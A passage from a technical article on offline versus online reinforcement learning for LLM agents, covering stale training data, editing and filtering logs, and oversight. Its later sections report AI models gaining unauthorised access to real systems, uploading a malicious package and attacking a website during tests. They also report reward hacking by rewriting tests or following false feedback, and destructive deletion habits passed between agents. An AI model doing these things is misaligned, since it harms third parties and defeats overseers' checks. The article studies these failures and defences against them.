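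Kim and colleagues advise against replacing the reference in DPO. If every round solves the penalised problem exactly, $K$ rounds multiply the starting probabilities by $e^{KR(\tau)/\lambda}$, and the policy eventually chooses only the highest-reward response. On the earlier results page, five such rounds with $\lambda = 0.5$ have the same effect as one with $\lambda = 0.1$, which raised the better action's probability to 99.9%. Kim and colleagues want to match a target distribution that keeps some variety. Huang and colleagues give different advice because they want the highest reward, which suits an agent that must buy the right pillow.

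### How old can the data get?

Standard GRPO works poorly on data that is more than slightly old. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16 lowered the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model with all three algorithms tested.

Treating old failures differently allows much longer intervals between refreshes. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained models on mathematics for 4,096 updates. Standard GRPO refreshed its rollouts 1,024 times, while their method, μ-GRPO, refreshed them four times. μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average. Both methods use the same number of responses, so the speedup comes from generating them in large batches and switching less often between generation and training.

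Simply collecting fresh responses less often did not work for GRPO. With the usual clipping limits, more and more tokens stopped contributing to training, and accuracy levelled off early. With looser limits, the model improved quickly and then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to failed responses containing a token that the current model had become at least 10,000 times less likely to write. Ignoring the tokens after it helped, but ignoring only that token did not. The current model would almost never write the text leading up to those later tokens, yet GRPO still trained on them at nearly full strength. μ-GRPO discards a failed response if it contains such a token.

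The same could happen in the shop. If the agent has almost stopped searching for "blankets", training on the clicks that followed an old blanket search changes its behaviour in states it now rarely reaches.

There is less evidence from agents. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing a result by Hou and colleagues on agentic tasks. At both model sizes, training collapsed when the rollouts were past a certain age, but importance weighting kept it stable.

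*Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested old data on WebShop with evolution strategies, which don't use action probabilities. The method makes random changes to the model's weights, measures how well each changed model performs, and moves the weights toward the better ones. With up-to-date results, the agent finished at 72.7%. When half the results came from policies up to 128 updates old, it finished at 66.4%, a loss of 6.3 points. In a harsher test, where nearly all the results were as old as possible, the loss was smaller, at 3.9 points, so some of the difference between these figures may be chance.

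Long attempts can also go out of date before training uses them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) counts the updates made while a trajectory waits to be used and adds a weighted count of those made while the model is still writing it. It then rejects the most outdated trajectories.

### When full interaction still wins

New actions at recorded states can't help if no recorded attempt comes near a solution. COBALT discards every attempt without a correct program, so problems that the reference model never solves contribute nothing to training. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with SFT on demonstrations. Online RL has the same difficulty at first, but it gains an advantage later, when progress on easier tasks takes the agent to states from which it can solve harder ones. Refreshing the log periodically provides some of this benefit, but only once per round.

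Full rollouts are also better at exposing mistakes that the agent can't undo. PivotRL always starts from the expert's history, so its agent never has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices. IterPO's critic can learn about delayed harm, but only from cases in the log. In a full rollout, the agent can make a wrong purchase and receive the low reward itself, but the developer needs a simulator or a resettable copy of the shop.

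In a changing environment, the age of the log matters even if the policy hasn't changed. IterPO's deployment periods can last days or weeks. If the shop redesigns its checkout page the day after collection ends, the agent keeps sampling new actions on the old page until the next deployment, and the critic keeps predicting how customers responded to the old design. Online training on the live site would include the new page in the next batch of rollouts.

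## What does a fixed log change for oversight and safety?

With a fixed log, a developer can read, filter and edit all the training data before the first update. The agent takes no actions in real systems during training. In online RL, each update depends on attempts the current model has just made, so nobody can review the whole training set in advance.

These advantages apply only to training. Collecting the log required running an agent, which for OffSeeker meant at least 54,000 attempts on the live web. An offline update can't delete a customer's files, but the behaviour policy could have deleted some during collection, and the trained agent could do so after release.

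### The risk of letting an unfinished agent act

*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had also disclosed models reaching real systems. The instructions in Anthropic's tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (The Next Web) reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

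Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept working on the exercises they had been given, and considers it unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new restriction, a classifier that checks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

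These incidents happened in tests, not in training, and the restriction is a containment measure unrelated to offline RL. But they show what one wrong network setting can do while a model is acting. In online RL, the model acts thousands of times and changes after every update, so a safety test of last week's checkpoint may not apply to this week's. A developer collecting a fixed log can use a model they have already tested and supervise a single round of collection. Where mistakes are permanent, even one round may be too risky. Lyu and colleagues list irreversible changes to production data among the reasons other developers train in simulators.

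Recorded attempts are also useful for investigating an incident. Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, then had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

### Editing the feedback in a log

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of editing to train programming agents with COBALT, in which the model writes one new program after each recorded history. They wanted to know what happens when the feedback in that history is wrong.

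The false feedback came from swapping the expected outputs of two of a problem's visible tests. For example, if a program should add up the digits of a number, the correct tests expect 3 for the input 12 and 9 for 45. After the swap, they expect 9 for 12 and 3 for 45, so a correct program fails both. The other visible tests stayed correct. After each attempt, the model received one failed test, which could be a real failure or a false one.

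All six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse as they revised their programs on 184 altered problems. Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because the model changes a program to satisfy faulty feedback while the model's weights stay the same. They counted a revision as hacking if it followed a false test, made the program pass that test, and passed all the correct visible tests.

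| Model | Before training | After training | After training with edited histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |

The increase in the middle column follows ordinary RL on single programs and then COBALT, so COBALT may not be responsible for all of it. A model that programs better also passes the correct tests more often, which makes more of its revisions eligible for the count. That can't explain much of the rise for Qwen3, though, because its score on the unaltered problems rose only from 47.4% to 56.9% while the count nearly quadrupled.

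For the last column, Chen and colleagues made the same swaps in the training problems. They ran the last program in each recorded history against the altered tests and replaced the real feedback with the false result. This required no new text from a model and produced 6,894 edited examples for Qwen3, which they added to the 13,112 originals. Hidden tests with correct answers still determined the reward, so following the false feedback was no longer rewarded.

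Without the edited examples, the trained Qwen3 model's success rate on the altered problems fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions, while with them it rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. The model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, the held-out benchmark, probably because it became more reluctant to act on correct feedback.

The edited examples worked best against crude cheating. Cases where Qwen3 wrote the false answer directly into the program fell from 435 to 15. Cases where it started solving a different problem without saying so fell from 249 to 64 and made up three quarters of the remaining cheating. The test used the same kind of swap as the training data. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant false feedback in a project's tests or code reviews, but they did not test the model against an attacker who adapts.

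Editing a log is harder if the model is trained to imitate the recorded responses. Suppose a developer changes the pillow's price on a logged page from 25 dollars to 35, above the buyer's limit. The next recorded action is still the purchase, so SFT would teach the agent to overspend. COBALT avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model to copy the recorded response.

### When the verifier is wrong

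Filtering is only as reliable as the verifier. If the verifier accepts a bad attempt, SFT trains the model to imitate that attempt on every pass through the log.

Verifier mistakes matter most on hard tasks. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeed and $f$ the share of failures that the verifier accepts by mistake. If it accepts every real success, the share of bad attempts in the filtered log is

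$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $f = 0.01$, this is 0.1% for a task the agent solves 90% of the time, but 16% for a task it solves 5% of the time. Giving hard tasks extra weight, as ENVS does, would also give these mistakes extra weight.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a small number of such mistakes. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and can change both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate check, which the model can't alter, determines whether the answer is correct.

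The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without encouragement, typically when it could not find a solution. A reviewer who read 100 random solutions from this log would have about a 30% chance of finding no cheats, since $0.988^{100} \approx 0.30$.

After SFT on the log, the models hardly ever cheated on the puzzles, so an evaluation at that point would have found little wrong. The cheating appeared during later online RL, which rewarded any solution that passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B did not learn to cheat when they went straight into online RL, but when they had SFT on the log first, their cheating rates during RL peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero either way.

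The log also seems to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target.

Removing every cheat from the log before SFT prevented all this. Qwen2.5-7B then almost never cheated in the same online RL and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. The correction took only one pass through the log, but it required an exact check of the answer, which Khalifa and colleagues had because arithmetic is easy to check. A developer working with research reports or customer-service conversations may have nothing better than the verifier that made the mistakes.

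### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Even a perfect check of outcomes may not be enough to make a log safe to train on, because an agent trained on whole responses also learns from the reasoning in them. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using GPT-4o-mini and programming problems that each included one incorrect test.

Researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases for the incorrect tests, and it cheated in 28% of its responses. They then sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats. A language model did most of the checking, and the researchers found two or three more cheats by hand, leaving 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

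After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, although every program in its training data was honest. When Azarbal and colleagues left the instruction in place during training, cheating decreased. The reasoning in the training examples probably explains the increase. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about satisfying the tests without being told to.

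The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every case, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

One reader of the original post noted that selecting honest responses could favour problems where cheating is unnatural, so responses that discuss cheating might be kept only because cheating wouldn't have worked. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this bias but may not remove it. Other readers asked for a test that trained on the programs without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be valuable. Until someone runs that test, the explanation is plausible but not established. Azarbal and colleagues also don't think this mechanism is why today's leading models cheat.

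Agent developers often collect data with a detailed prompt and train with a shorter one, so they could create a similar mismatch by accident. In this case a careful reader could find the warning signs, because the suspicious reasoning is in the text. It would be sensible to search the log for that reasoning as well as for bad outcomes.

### Traits that filtering can miss

A model trained on a log may pick up some traits that reviewers can't see in the log. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the sequences. The second model became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

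Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in agents. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing a report. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "clean", and trained a student model on the rest.

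The test gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action. In one version the student only wrote a plan, while in another it could investigate first and its actions changed a simulated system. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B students of different teachers.

| Teacher's training | Plans that start with a destructive action | Simulated tasks that end in destruction |
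|---|---|---|
| No teacher (original model) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| The deletion tasks, with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| The deletion tasks | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The harmless teacher's student also made more destructive plans than the original model, apparently because it had learned to write short plans that commit to one action. That difference disappeared once the agents could investigate, but the deletion teacher's effect remained. When a task explicitly prohibited destruction, students broke the rule 0 to 3% of the time in every condition but one, where the rate was 14.1%.

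A language model checked the 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of destruction and flagged only one. In a trial, it had correctly flagged all five destructive plans. Removing the flagged plan and training again didn't reduce the effect.

The filter itself may have carried information, because it removed far more of the biased teacher's plans than of the others' and so changed the mix of tasks left in the log. The student trained on 64 remaining plans was destructive 59.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the student trained on 127 plans and 8.8% for the one trained on 245. This pattern doesn't prove that filtering caused the transfer, because a more strongly biased teacher would lose more plans and might also have more influence on its student. With larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the transfer still occurred.

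It is unclear how far these results extend. The students trained on short written plans, an average of about 145 per student, rather than on long trajectories with real observations. Results also varied widely between training runs. On Terminal-Bench, which uses real command-line tasks, the student showed a similar bias on 2 of 26 tasks in a single run, which could be chance.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how general the original effect is. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

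$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and $\alpha$ scales the change. Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with several animals. In the wolf experiment, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% after training at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The 50.4% also fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard system prompt that had been present during training.

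Dang and colleagues used LoRA for every model, so nobody knows whether the deletion bias would survive full fine-tuning. But LoRA is common in practice, and agents often run with the same system prompt they had in training. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the teacher before using its data. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, which means running them, preferably in a simulation.

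### Is online training easier to oversee?

Online RL gives a model many more chances to find a flaw in the verifier than a fixed log does. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on a way to cheat. A log of 1,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such cheat. The 15,360 rollouts that ARPO used would have about a 78% chance, even if the model never got better at finding cheats.

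Online training also reinforces a cheat as soon as it works. If one of eight rollouts passes by cheating and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the cheating rollout an advantage of about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. The updated model is then more likely to cheat. In a fixed log, the number of cheats stays the same, although repeated training can make the agent more likely to copy them.

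Models don't always find the flaws, though. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues put straight into online RL learned to cheat. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

With online training, a developer can see a new failure develop and respond to it. In the arithmetic experiments, the models' test scores kept rising while their real success rates fell, so anyone measuring both could see the problem. Khalifa and colleagues also reduced the reward whenever a program that compared the files detected that the model had tampered with them. This kept cheating below 20% and allowed real performance to recover, even though the SFT log still contained the original cheats. Instructions not to tamper also reduced cheating,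 but real performance collapsed.

Such a penalty requires a detector that runs on every rollout and recognises the cheat. Filtering a log requires a more reliable judgement, but only once per attempt, so a developer can use slower checks or human review. The filter can't catch a cheat that the agent invents later, whereas monitoring during online training might.

If a developer discovers a verifier flaw after offline training, they can correct the verifier, rescore the stored attempts and retrain from the original weights. After online training, they have to go back to a checkpoint from before the cheating began and collect new rollouts, because the later ones came from a model that had already learned to cheat. Rescoring works only if the log contains the evidence the corrected verifier needs. If the shop's log recorded the purchase but not the page with the washing instructions, even a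 better verifier couldn't check whether the agent had bought the right pillow.
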